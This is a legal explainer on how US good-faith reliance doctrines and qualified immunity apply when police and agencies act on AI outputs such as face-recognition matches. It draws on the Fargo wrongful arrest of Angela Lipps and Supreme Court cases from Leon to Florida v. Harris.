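# Good-Faith Reliance and Official Accountability When Officials Defer to AI

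## What do good-faith reliance doctrines excuse?

Good-faith reliance doctrines are legal rules that protect officials who acted on a source that turned out to be wrong, such as a warrant that a judge should not have signed, a statute that a court later struck down, or a police record that nobody had updated. In American criminal procedure, the main one is the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from an unconstitutional search if the police reasonably relied on such a source. Qualified immunity is a related defence for officials who are sued. Courts built both rules around human mistakes, but officials now also act on AI outputs, such as face matches, fraud flags, risk scores and drafted text. American courts have only begun to decide how far these rules protect an official when the output is wrong.

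In 2025 police in and around Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had defrauded several banks. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a suspect's fake ID card through Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of photos from the internet. The software returned a social-media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also searched the surveillance photos of the woman in the banks. A Fargo detective requested an arrest warrant, a judge signed it on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps two weeks later. She spent more than five months in jail in two states, as Sottile recounts in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest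 a Tennessee woman for crimes*, before her lawyer found bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

Even a flawless search of that photo could only have identified the person pictured on the card, and a thief has little reason to use her own picture. So the software's result was one error among several, and the people involved can each blame someone else. West Fargo police say they never had enough evidence to charge anyone. According to the legal website FindLaw, Fargo's chief has pointed out that the county prosecutor's office filed for the warrant and a judge agreed. Lipps's own complaint mentions unrelated probation matters in Tennessee, which account for part of her time in jail. She is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. The city denies her claims and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask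 judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

### Four consequences of an official's error

After an error like the one in Fargo, a court may exclude evidence, award damages or set a decision aside, and the official's employer may impose discipline. The official's good faith affects each of these legal consequences differently.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A judge may issue a warrant only on probable cause, meaning facts that give a fair probability that a person committed a crime or that evidence is in a particular place. The judge learns those facts from a warrant affidavit, an officer's sworn statement, and cannot weigh what the officer leaves out. In a Cleveland case now on appeal, a detective swore that he had "received an identification" of a suspect from a police intelligence centre. He did not mention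 that it came from a face search that had returned at least eight photos. The trial court threw out the evidence.

That ruling applied the exclusionary rule, which usually bars prosecutors from proving guilt at a criminal trial with evidence from an unconstitutional police search or seizure. Judges made the rule to deter police misconduct, and the good-faith exception follows from that purpose, because excluding evidence deters nobody if the officer did what any careful officer would have done. Courts look for objectively reasonable reliance, meaning reliance that a well-trained official would have thought lawful, whatever the official in question privately believed. An officer who lies to or recklessly misleads the judge loses the protection, as Dixon explains in *The Good Faith Exception*, a guide for North Carolina practitioners. Critics think the exception leaves too little of the rule.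 Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, argue that it blocks any meaningful remedy for several core violations of the Fourth Amendment. The exclusionary rule could not help Lipps, because it helps only people whom prosecutors try to convict, and prosecutors dropped her case.

She wants damages. A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, lets a person sue a state or local official who violated their federal rights. The official can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A right is clearly established when earlier court decisions are close enough to the facts to warn every reasonable official that the conduct was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service (2023) quotes the Supreme Court's view that the immunity covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the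 law".

An official's honesty matters little in these suits. The Supreme Court allowed a "good faith defense" in 1967 but turned to an objective test in 1982, according to a history by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. An official who sincerely believes an arrest is lawful can therefore lose if earlier cases plainly forbade it, while acting out of spite doesn't prevent a win if no earlier case did.

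The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Owen v. City of Independence, Missouri* (1980) that a city, unlike its officers, cannot use the officers' good faith as a defense. But a plaintiff suing a city must show that its own policy or custom caused the violation (the Monell rule, after an earlier case). This is why Lipps also alleges that Fargo failed to train and supervise officers in the use of face recognition, as ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports.

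Outside criminal law, the usual remedy is for a court to set the decision aside. Suppose an agency stops a family's food assistance because software flagged the claim as fraudulent. A federal court reviewing a federal agency applies the Administrative Procedure Act, and most states have similar laws. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court checks that the agency considered the relevant facts and gave a reasoned explanation. A caseworker's sincere trust in the flag is no defence, since the court is judging the decision and its reasons. The court does not need to find anyone at fault, and ordinarily nobody pays damages, but the agency has to decide again. Good faith still matters indirectly, because courts presume that officials did their duty properly (the presumption of regularity) unless the family brings evidence that they did not. That can be hard when the family does not know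 that software played any part.

Discipline is the least a matter of law of the four, and the one where an official's actual state of mind probably counts for most. Under Fargo's rules a sustained complaint can lead to dismissal, but the police chief said there might be no discipline in the Lipps case because he had found no "malicious or intentional conduct" (KFGO, *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026). The chief in Columbine Valley, Colorado, was sterner with a sergeant who had used data from licence-plate readers to accuse the wrong woman of stealing a $25 package. The letter of reprimand, which The Colorado Sun (2025) obtained, required training in de-escalation, community relations and interviewing, none of which has much to do with interpreting the data.

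### The AI outputs that officials act on

Licence-plate readers are roadside cameras whose software turns each passing plate into text and logs the time and place. Police search the log or receive an alert when a wanted plate goes by. A correct reading can still mislead, because it shows that a car was on a road but doesn't show who took a parcel from a porch. Gunshot detectors are networks of microphones with software that classifies loud bangs and sends officers to the spot. Some schools have cameras with software meant to detect weapons. In October 2025 one such system flagged a bag of Doritos as a gun, and police in Baltimore County handcuffed a 17-year-old, Taki Allen, outside his high school.

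Risk scores are assigned to places or people. Some police departments send patrols to neighbourhoods that score high, and in many courts judges deciding on bail see an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Fraud flags mark benefit claims or tax returns as suspicious, and an agency may stop payment because of a flag. A newer use of AI is drafting text. Officers use language models to write police reports, and agencies can use them to write letters and the reasons for a decision. A draft can contain an invented fact in fluent prose, which the official then signs.

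Most alerts, scores and flags rest on a probability and a threshold. *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, an article in The Conversation by the researchers Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, describes the threshold as a control knob. Lowering it catches more real threats but also raises more false alarms. Vendors or agencies choose the setting, usually out of public view, and the officer who gets the alert may not see a number at all. If the officer does see a confidence score of 95 per cent, that is the model's own figure, and it can be taken to mean that the model is right 19 times in 20 only if someone has checked it against real outcomes.

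### How a face search works

Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one comparison, which checks a face against a single stored face, while a police search is one-to-many, checking a face against many stored faces. The following account of police searches draws on the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and its allies filed in support of the defendant in the Cleveland case. The brief is advocacy, but its description of the mechanism is not much disputed.

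An officer begins with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features, and compares that template with those of every photo in a gallery. The gallery may hold arrest photos, driving-licence photos or, in Clearview's case, pictures from the web. The software scores each photo for similarity and returns the highest-scoring ones as a candidate list. The list's length depends on the system and its settings; a Detroit police employee testified that theirs could reach 500 photos. A human analyst then picks one person from the list, or nobody.

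A similarity score is the algorithm's rating of how alike two pictures are. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on whether the right person is in the gallery. If she is not, the software will usually still return the faces most similar to hers.

The size of the gallery also matters. Suppose an algorithm gives two strangers a very high score once in every ten million comparisons (an invented rate). A search of ten million arrest photos would then turn up about one such stranger. Clearview advertises more than 70 billion images, and searching that many would produce about 7,000 false high scores, though several might belong to one person. The strangers at the top of the list would look extremely similar to the person in the search photo.

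This weakens the final human check. The analyst compares faces by eye, but the software has already selected them for their resemblance, so finding one adds little. The brief cites work by the psychologist David White and colleagues, who found that people choosing from candidate lists make errors about half the time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, can worsen the problem.

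For these reasons, police policies commonly treat a face match as an investigative lead that may start an inquiry but that someone must confirm before any arrest or search. Fargo adopted such a policy on 25 March 2026, the day after its police chief publicly apologized. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause, and investigators must record what else supports the identification, such as bank records.

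### Why an AI error differs from a clerk's error

The nearest precedent for a wrong AI output is a wrong entry in a police computer. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed evidence from an arrest on a warrant that no longer existed, because the failure to update the record was "isolated negligence". The Court left room for a different result if the negligence is recurring or systemic, meaning that carelessness is widespread in how an agency keeps its records or uses its tools.

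Face searches routinely produce errors, because at most one person on a candidate list can be the right one and the rest are wrong even when the search succeeds. Errors can also vary by race. The ACLU's brief cites 2019 tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, in which some algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Those figures are old for this field, and they varied widely between algorithms. The brief also counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests after incorrect matches, mostly of Black people. Nobody can calculate an error rate from that count, because police seldom disclose their searches and the total number is unknown.

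A clerk's error usually leaves a correct record somewhere else, and in *Herring* the staff discovered the mistake quickly. A detective with a false match has no second file to check, and the face in front of him really does look like the suspect's. Only someone who collects the outcomes of many searches, in practice the agency or the vendor, can see a pattern of false matches. The agency also bought the tool, accepted its settings and decided who needed training. The careless person may be a manager who never saw the case, while the good-faith exception and qualified immunity mostly concern the officer who did. Responsibility is harder to assign in Fargo, because the tool belonged to another department and Fargo's chief said that Fargo's leadership had not known of it.

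An officer at the roadside who reads that a driver has an outstanding warrant has no particular reason to doubt it. By contrast, Clearview's results in the Cleveland case carried a warning on every page that they were only leads and that police must verify them independently. A detective who has read that warning may honestly believe in the match, but he will find it harder to argue that a well-trained officer would have relied on it without verifying it.

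## How did courts come to excuse police who relied on others' errors?

Before 1984 an officer's good faith did little to prevent the exclusion of evidence from an unconstitutional search. The Supreme Court created the exclusionary rule in 1914, after officers entered a man's home without a warrant and took his papers, and extended it to state courts in 1961. For decades many judges treated exclusion as part of the Fourth Amendment itself, so prosecutors could not use what police found in an unconstitutional search. In 1974 the Court called exclusion a judge-made deterrent, which opened the way to exceptions. Between 1984 and 2011 it admitted evidence in cases where police had relied on a judge, a legislature, a court clerk, another police department or an appeals court.

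### A judge's warrant

In August 1981 an informant of unproven reliability told police in Burbank, California, that two people were selling drugs from their house. He had seen one sale there, about five months earlier. Officers watched that house and two others, and saw visitors leave with small packages. Cyril Rombach, an experienced narcotics officer, wrote a long affidavit, several prosecutors reviewed it, and a state judge signed a search warrant. The searches produced large quantities of drugs. A federal trial court later decided, in what it called a close case, that the affidavit did not establish probable cause. It accepted that Rombach had acted in good faith but threw out part of the evidence.

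In *United States v. Alberto Leon* (1984), the government did not contest the ruling that the warrant lacked probable cause. It asked the Supreme Court only whether the evidence had to be excluded, and six justices held that it did not. Justice Byron White's majority opinion considered separately whether exclusion would deter judges and police. He wrote that the rule was not meant for judges, and that nobody had shown they were inclined to ignore the Fourth Amendment. He added that judges have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds, so losing the evidence would hardly trouble them. The officer had taken his facts to a judge, as the law requires, and once the judge signs the warrant, "there is literally nothing more the policeman can do". The majority thought the benefit of exclusion was marginal or nonexistent, and that it did not justify keeping reliable evidence from juries and letting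 some guilty people go free.

But the police had chosen what to put in the affidavit, and a department that lost its evidence might write better affidavits. White rejected this argument as speculative. The Court had little data either way, and its opinion quotes a remark that no researcher had yet established whether the exclusionary rule deters anybody. Justice Harry Blackmun joined the majority but called its decision "unavoidably provisional" because it rested on a guess about how police would behave. He thought the Court should reconsider if the guess proved wrong. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, accused the majority of exaggerating exclusion's costs and dismissing its benefits. He thought exclusion worked mainly on institutions, which make sure officers follow the rules because the institutions lose evidence when officers break them.

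The *Leon* majority predicted that defendants would go on challenging doubtful warrants. For *In the Absence of Scrutiny*, Gulati, Knight and Levi (2013) interviewed about thirty federal magistrate judges, who handle most federal warrant applications. They write that *Leon* significantly reduced defendants' incentive to challenge warrants that lacked probable cause. We can't tell from about thirty interviews how many weak warrants judges now sign, but the finding is consistent with Brennan's warning that the exception would insulate magistrate judges from review.

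Reliance on a warrant still has to be objectively reasonable, and the majority in *Leon* named four situations in which it is not:

- The officer who swore the affidavit misled the judge with a statement that he knew to be false, or would have known to be false if he had not recklessly disregarded the truth.
- The judge abandoned the judicial role. White's example was a 1979 case in which a town justice joined the police on a raid of an adult bookshop and decided on the spot what they should seize.
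- The affidavit offered so little that no officer could reasonably have believed in probable cause. Lawyers call such an affidavit "bare bones".
- The warrant itself was plainly defective, for example because it did not say which place to search or what to look for.

Rombach's affidavit fell into none of these categories, since it described a long investigation and thoughtful judges could disagree about it. All four concern things an officer knows or can see for himself, and none plainly covers a warrant that looks sound but rests on a source the officer has no way of knowing is unreliable.

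### A legislature's statute

Three years later the justices applied the same reasoning to an unconstitutional law. Illinois required licensed dealers in used cars and car parts to let officials inspect their records and premises without a warrant "at any reasonable time during the night or day". On 5 July 1981 Leilan McNally, a Chicago detective who regularly made such inspections, visited a wrecking yard and asked for its records. An employee could not find them but gave him a pad listing about five purchases and let him look at the cars. McNally checked serial numbers on his mobile computer and found three stolen cars and a fourth with its identification number removed. The next day, in an unrelated lawsuit, a federal judge held the law unconstitutional because it left officers too free to decide whom to search and when.

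In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), five Supreme Court justices voted to admit the evidence. The legislature had made the error, and Blackmun, who wrote the opinion, did not expect a detective to second-guess a law unless it was clearly unconstitutional. He thought exclusion would deter even less here than in *Leon*, because an officer who seeks a warrant can learn to write a better affidavit, while Detective McNally had no affidavit to improve. Legislators pass laws for broad purposes, not to win particular prosecutions, and they learn of their mistakes when courts strike laws down. After that happened in Illinois, the legislature soon limited how often and how long inspectors could search.

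The yard's operators pointed out that a bad warrant usually harms one person, while a bad statute exposes a whole industry. Blackmun answered that courts could weigh the number of people affected, but that this number could not justify exclusion if exclusion would deter nobody. By that reasoning, a defendant could not get evidence excluded just by showing that a faulty tool had produced the same error in thousands of cases.

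Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that the Court in *Leon* had trusted judges because of their tradition of independence, a reason that does not apply to elected politicians. Under the majority's rule, police still cannot rely on a statute if the legislature wholly abandoned its duty to pass constitutional laws, or if a reasonable officer should have known that the law was invalid.

### A court clerk's computer entry

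*Leon* and *Krull* concerned mistakes of judgement by people with the authority to make the decision. The next case concerned data, which is closer to the way police use software today. In January 1991 a Phoenix officer, Bryan Sargent, saw Isaac Evans driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The computer in Sargent's patrol car showed a suspended licence and an outstanding warrant for a minor offence, but a justice of the peace had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier. Sargent arrested Evans, who dropped a hand-rolled cigarette that smelled of marijuana, and officers found a bag of the drug under a car seat.

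Court clerks were supposed to telephone the sheriff's office whenever a judge cancelled a warrant, and to note the call in the file. Neither Evans's file nor the sheriff's office had a record of a call, so a clerk had probably forgotten to make it. The trial judge excluded the marijuana because the state was at fault, without deciding which office had made the mistake. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), seven Supreme Court justices rejected that approach. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that if a court employee made the mistake, exclusion would not prevent similar ones, because court clerks do not investigate crimes and gain nothing from convictions. Exclusion would not change how an officer like Sargent acted either, since even the trial judge thought Sargent would have neglected his duty by ignoring the warrant on his screen.

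Rehnquist also relied on the chief clerk's testimony that such errors happened about once every three or four years. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed to a later passage in the transcript, which showed that after the mistake came to light, the clerk's staff searched their files and found three more warrants whose cancellation the police had not heard about.

O'Connor agreed with the majority about the clerk but wrote separately that an officer who is innocent of a clerk's error can still act unreasonably by trusting the record system as a whole. Police could not reasonably trust a system, their own or another agency's, that had "no mechanism to ensure its accuracy" and regularly caused wrongful arrests. She compared record systems to informants. If an informant doesn't explain how he knows something, police need other grounds for thinking him reliable, and she saw no reason to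 examine a database less closely. The comparison can also help the police, because one mistake by a sufficiently reliable source does not cancel the probable cause it supplied. She concluded that police may enjoy the advantages of the new technology but may not "rely on it blindly".

Only two other justices joined her opinion, so it did not bind lower courts. It is still the passage in these early cases that best fits an AI tool, because it focuses on how an agency checks its tool more than on the single error. Justice David Souter suggested that if computer errors led to too many false arrests, judges might have to aim the exclusionary rule at the government as a whole and not just at the police. The Court left that possibility open.

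### Another department's stale warrant

In *Evans*, Rehnquist left open what should happen if the police themselves had kept the bad record. That question arose in Alabama in July 2004, when Bennie Herring came to the Coffee County sheriff's department to collect something from his impounded truck. Mark Anderson, an investigator who knew him, asked the warrant clerk whether Herring was wanted. She found nothing, so Anderson had her call neighbouring Dale County, whose computer showed an active warrant for failing to appear in court. Anderson and a deputy followed Herring out and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and, in his truck, a pistol that he could not lawfully possess because he had a felony conviction. Meanwhile, Dale County's clerk looked for the paper warrant to fax it and learned that a court had recalled it five months earlier. Her correction reached Anderson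 within 10 to 15 minutes, but he had already arrested Herring.

In *Herring*, the person who had failed to update the database worked for law enforcement, so the U.S. Supreme Court could not rely on the point that the exclusionary rule was never aimed at whoever made the mistake. By five votes to four, it instead considered how bad the mistake was. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that police conduct must be "sufficiently deliberate that exclusion can meaningfully deter it" and culpable enough for that deterrence to justify losing the evidence. He described such conduct as "deliberate, reckless, or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence".

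That sentence restates the earlier cases as a test with two parts: how culpable the police were and whether the deterrence justifies losing the evidence. The officers in *Leon*, *Krull* and *Evans* had done nothing wrong, so they easily pass. Roberts went further and let the government use evidence even when the police had been careless, as long as the carelessness was isolated and some way removed from the arrest. He noted that the officers in the cases that created the exclusionary rule had broken into homes or seized every paper in an office, and he thought a forgotten database entry was far from such abuses. He also drew on *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), under which a careless false statement in an affidavit does not invalidate the warrant.

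Although the test includes words such as "deliberate", Roberts insisted that it is objective. A court may consider the particular officer's knowledge and experience, but not his motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who wrote the main dissent, did not see how the Court could focus on deliberate conduct without examining anyone's state of mind.

Ginsburg's central objection was that exclusion does deter carelessness. Negligence law assumes that people take more care when they are liable for their mistakes, and she saw no reason to treat a sheriff's department differently. Dale County's warrant database had no electronic link to the court clerk's office, which was in the basement of the same building. Staff had to find the paper warrant, return it and correct the database by hand, and nobody routinely checked the result. Quoting her own *Evans* dissent, she argued that the risk of losing evidence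 encourages "policymakers and systems managers to monitor the performance of the systems" that they install. Roberts conceded that exclusion might have some deterrent effect, but he did not think it justified letting guilty defendants go free.

The two also disagreed about how much was known about the database. Roberts found no evidence that errors in Dale County were routine. Anderson had never had reason to doubt the county's warrant information, and neither county's clerk could remember a similar mix-up. Ginsburg noted that the Dale County clerk had at first testified to problems "several times", but the clerk later said she had misspoken, and the trial judge believed her. On this evidence the majority probably had the stronger argument about Dale County, but the evidence consisted of three people's memories, and no one had audited the records.

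Ginsburg doubted the limits that the majority opinion set. Roberts wrote that excluding evidence would be justified if the police had been reckless in maintaining a warrant system or had knowingly made false entries. He added, quoting O'Connor's warning from *Evans*, that officers might be reckless to rely on the system at all if a defendant demonstrated systemic errors. Ginsburg asked how a poor defendant could prove such errors. Without access to the database he could not use the limit, but giving him access would require courts to order disclosure and perhaps audits, which would burden everybody. Roberts did not say how the defendant should get the proof.

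Roberts also did not reply to Ginsburg's argument that Herring had no other remedy. She expected qualified immunity to shield Anderson and the *Monell* rule to shield his department, while the employee who made the error might never be identifiable. She also thought the ruling would hit innocent people hardest. Like Lipps, they have no evidence for a court to exclude.

Herring's lawyers had warned that departments would keep their officers ignorant on purpose. Roberts called that fear unfounded because courts consider the conduct of every officer involved. Under *Leon*, an officer already could not obtain a warrant with a bare-bones affidavit and then have colleagues who did not know of its weakness carry out the search. Considering every officer's conduct may matter for AI outputs, which analysts often pass to detectives who did not run the software. But it helps a defendant only if someone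 in the chain was more than negligent.

Justice Stephen Breyer would have excluded evidence whenever police personnel had made the record-keeping error and admitted it when a court employee had, a rule that is easier to apply than a case-by-case judgement about culpability. Roberts replied that *Evans* could not have settled the matter that way, since it had expressly left open the question of police errors.

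### An appeals court's precedent

In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a car search that binding decisions of the regional federal appeals court allowed at the time. Officers in Alabama had arrested a driver for drunk driving and her passenger, Willie Davis, for giving a false name. After handcuffing both and putting them in patrol cars, the officers searched the car and found a revolver in Davis's jacket. While Davis's appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that police generally may not search a car this way once its occupants are restrained and cannot reach into it.

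The new ruling applied to Davis, so the search had violated his rights, but seven justices agreed that the gun was admissible. According to the UNC School of Government's *Davis v. United States*, the Court held that the exclusionary rule does not apply when police comply with binding precedent that a court later overrules. The Court again reasoned that any mistake belonged to the appeals judges, and that punishing officers for obeying them would deter only "conscientious police work", a phrase from Justice Samuel Alito's opinion that the Alameda County District Attorney's Office quotes in its summary.

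Alito applied the culpability test from *Herring*, extending it beyond warrant databases. Breyer objected in dissent that if the Court really meant to exclude evidence only after deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent violations, the good-faith exception would swallow the exclusionary rule, because ordinary, honest mistakes about whether there is enough evidence for a search would also go without a remedy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not with all of Alito's reasoning, stressed that the case did not concern unsettled law, where no binding precedent authorises the search. Police who use a new technology will often be in that position.

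The Court also repeated in *Davis* that the Constitution does not itself require exclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States* (2011), a report for lawmakers, says this supports the view that Congress has substantial power to decide when the exclusionary rule applies in federal courts. If so, Congress could, for example, require or forbid judges to exclude evidence from searches that relied on an unverified face match.

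### When a reasonable mistake is no violation

In all five cases the justices accepted or assumed that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, and then asked whether to exclude the evidence. *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014) shows that some police mistakes don't violate the Amendment at all, so the question of exclusion never arises. A sergeant stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out. The car's owner, Nicholas Heien, consented to a search, and police found cocaine. A state appeals court later read North Carolina's old-fashioned traffic code to require only one working brake light, which meant that the driver had broken no law and the sergeant had stopped the car because of a mistake about the law.

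Eight justices still held the stop lawful. Courts had long accepted that officers may act on reasonable mistakes of fact, and Roberts saw no reason to treat a reasonable mistake of law differently. The code was confusing because another provision seemed to require every rear lamp to work. Roberts added that officers gain nothing from studying the law sloppily under this standard, which is less forgiving than qualified immunity. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Ginsburg, would limit such excuses to laws that are genuinely hard to interpret. Sotomayor, the only dissenter, thought the law's meaning should not depend on what an officer could reasonably think it means.

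Under *Heien*, police who make a reasonable mistake of law have violated nobody's rights, so there is no ground for excluding evidence or for a damages suit under § 1983. A good-faith ruling admits the evidence but does not undo the violation, so the victim can at least try to sue. Roberts had hinted at the same point about mistakes of fact in *Herring*, where he noted that an arrest based on reasonable but mistaken assumptions is not necessarily unconstitutional. A prosecutor defending an arrest that followed from a wrong AI output can therefore argue that the mistake was reasonable and the arrest lawful and, if the court disagrees, that the officers relied on the output in good faith.

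### States that refuse the exception

The Supreme Court's decisions set a minimum that states may exceed. In *Evans*, Rehnquist wrote that state courts are "absolutely free" to read their own constitutions more protectively, and that Arizona could look for its own solutions to the problems that computers bring to law enforcement.

Minnesota's supreme court refused to excuse such reliance in *State v. Malecha* (2024), on facts very close to those of *Evans*. A judge had cancelled a warrant, but a clerical error by court staff left it appearing active. Officers arrested Malecha on the warrant and found drugs. The trial court excluded the drugs, but the state court of appeals reversed because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The state supreme court sided with the trial court, holding that the arrest was unlawful under Minnesota's constitution and that the officers' reasonable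 belief in the warrant did not make the evidence admissible.

Minnesota accepts a narrow form of the exception. In 2015 its supreme court admitted a blood test that police had taken without a warrant, in reliance on binding precedent that a later decision undid, much as in *Davis*. In *Malecha* the court refused to extend the exception to a mistake in the court system's records. The outcome resembles what Stevens had wanted in *Evans*, because the state loses the evidence when any part of it keeps a false record, however careful the officer was. A reasonable belief in a faulty record therefore helps police much less in Minnesota than it would in a federal prosecution.

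Other state courts rejected *Leon* itself. New Jersey's supreme court did so in *State v. Novembrino* (1987), out of concern that the exception would weaken the probable cause requirement. Pennsylvania's supreme court followed in *Commonwealth v. Edmunds* (1991), where the affidavit did not say when the informants had seen marijuana growing. The Pennsylvania judges saw their state's exclusionary rule as a protection of privacy as well as a deterrent, so the officer's good faith was not enough to admit the evidence. Connecticut, Vermont and New Mexico have also declined to follow *Leon* under their own constitutions.

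Each of these rulings binds only the courts of its own state. A federal judge in Minneapolis applies *Herring* even if the arresting officers work for the city, so evidence from the same arrest may be inadmissible in a county prosecution but admissible in a federal one.

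## Is an AI output a source that police may rely on?

In every Supreme Court case on good-faith reliance, it was clear who had made the mistake, such as a judge, a legislature or a clerk. It is less clear who made the mistake when an AI output is wrong. Lawyers can compare the output to five older things that police rely on: a neutral outsider's record, a police database, an agency's own rule, a drug-sniffing dog and a bulletin from a fellow officer. These comparisons lead to different results when the model is wrong.

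The dog and the bulletin matter when a court decides whether the police had enough suspicion to act. If the police had enough suspicion, the search or arrest was lawful even if they got the wrong person. The prosecutor has to argue good faith only if the police lacked that suspicion, and then it matters whether they relied on an outsider, a database or themselves.

### What a "93% match" proves

Suppose police search a gallery of 10 million faces, and the software wrongly gives a stranger a score above its threshold once in a million comparisons. (Both figures are invented.) The police should expect this many false candidates:

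10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the thief's photo is also in the gallery and the software finds it, the list has about 11 names. A person picked from it at random has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 per cent, of being the thief. If the thief's photo has only an even chance of being in the gallery, the figure falls to about 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

The software might print "93% match" beside all 11 names. That cannot mean each person has a 93 per cent chance of being guilty, because only one of the 11 can be the thief, and the chances would add up to more than 1,000 per cent.

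This calculation assumes that everyone on the list is equally likely to be the thief. With a clear photo, the real thief would probably score higher than the strangers, so the chance that the top match is the thief would be better than 1 in 11. But if the thief is not in the gallery, the top match is a stranger.

Other evidence can greatly change the odds. Suppose the police have good reason to think that the thief lives in a particular town, and that the gallery holds 10,000 faces from there, including the thief's. The expected number of false candidates from that town is only 0.01, so a candidate who lives there is very likely the thief. This reasoning works only if the police learned about the town independently of the match.

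### A minivan with a temporary tag

Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, analyzed similar numbers as a federal appeals judge in *United States v. Esquivel-Rios* (Tenth Circuit, 2013). Andrew Dean, a Kansas state trooper, noticed a minivan on Interstate 70 with a temporary Colorado registration tag. The tag looked genuine and had not expired, but Dean asked a dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher found no record of it but added that "Colorado temp tags usually don't return". Dean stopped the van only because of the missing record. He got permission to search it and found over a pound of methamphetamine in a secret compartment.

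Courts had often upheld stops like this one. A missing record suggests that the tag may be forged, and a traffic stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than probable cause. Gorsuch pointed out that the inference also depends on how many genuine tags are missing, a problem he summed up as "garbage in, garbage out." If 200 of 1,000 tags are forged and another 301 are genuine but missing from the database, about 40 per cent of failed checks involve a forgery, which he thought very likely enough for a stop. If only 5 are forged and 496 genuine ones are missing, the same number of checks fail, but fewer than 1 per cent involve a forgery.

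At 9 per cent, the candidates in the face search above fall between his two examples, and an arrest requires more evidence than a stop. Gorsuch did not want trial judges to become statisticians in every case, and he accepted that other facts could make up for a weak database, but Dean had none. The record did not even show the database's name, so the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to find out how it worked.

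### A drug-sniffing dog

Police would probably benefit most if courts treated AI tools like trained drug-detection dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), sheriff's officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate and walked his dog, Aldo, around it. Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the drugs that Aldo could detect, but he found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, but this time Wheetley found nothing of interest in the truck.

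The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a Florida Supreme Court rule that a drug dog's signal could not establish probable cause unless the police produced a full set of records, including how often the dog had signalled in the field when officers found nothing. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that field records can mislead in both directions. Nobody discovers the drugs that a dog misses, and a signal at an empty truck may be a correct response to a lingering smell. Controlled tests are a better measure, since the testers know where the drugs are. If a "bona fide organization" has certified a dog after such tests, or the dog has recently passed a training programme, a court can presume that its signal gives probable cause. The defendant can argue that the tests were too lax, that the handler cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions.

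On this view, a wrong face match violates nobody's rights if the tool did well in testing, and one or two known errors prove little. Justice Kagan added that courts do not judge probable cause in hindsight. The tester can be a private company, like the one that certified the drug dog Aldo. Aldo's certificate had expired before the first search, but his weekly training made up for that.

Software should be easier to test than a dog, because a laboratory can run the same program on millions of photos. But a test result that justifies trusting a dog may not justify trusting a face search. Aldo sniffed one truck that Wheetley had already stopped, and its driver was shaking and breathing rapidly. A face search compares one picture with millions, so a judge would need an error rate for a gallery of that size and for photos as poor as the one the police used.

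Kagan's reasons for distrusting field records are also weaker here. A dog that alerts on an empty truck may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, but if bank records show that a woman was in Tennessee during a fraud in Fargo, the face match to her was wrong. Field records of face searches would still have gaps, because police may never find out whether a candidate they ignored was the culprit. Kagan also expected police to want accurate dogs, since bad ones waste time and put officers at needless risk. An officer with a bad dog finds an empty truck within minutes, while the false match in the Lipps case went uncorrected for months.

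Harris's lawyer could have challenged Aldo's training in the trial court but chose not to. A defendant may find a company's software much harder to challenge. Fraerman (2024), in *Relying on Unreliable Tech*, argues that the Fourth Amendment gives defendants no meaningful way to contest the reliability of gunshot detectors, face recognition and rapid DNA machines, which police adopt without screening them first. She thinks outside regulation is necessary, and that courts should exclude evidence if police keep using unreliable tools. The privacy group EPIC anticipated the problem in its *Harris* brief, which urged the justices to require research and national standards for future investigative techniques. Kagan's opinion leaves each defendant to contest the quality of the testing.

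### A fellow officer's bulletin

Police often act on a colleague's word without knowing the evidence behind it. In November 1964 a Wyoming sheriff received a tip about who had broken into a bar in Saratoga. He swore a complaint that named Harold Whiteley and another man but gave no reasons. He then obtained an arrest warrant and put out a radio bulletin. Late that night, police in Laramie spotted the men's car, arrested them both and found burglary tools and old coins from a Saratoga hardware store.

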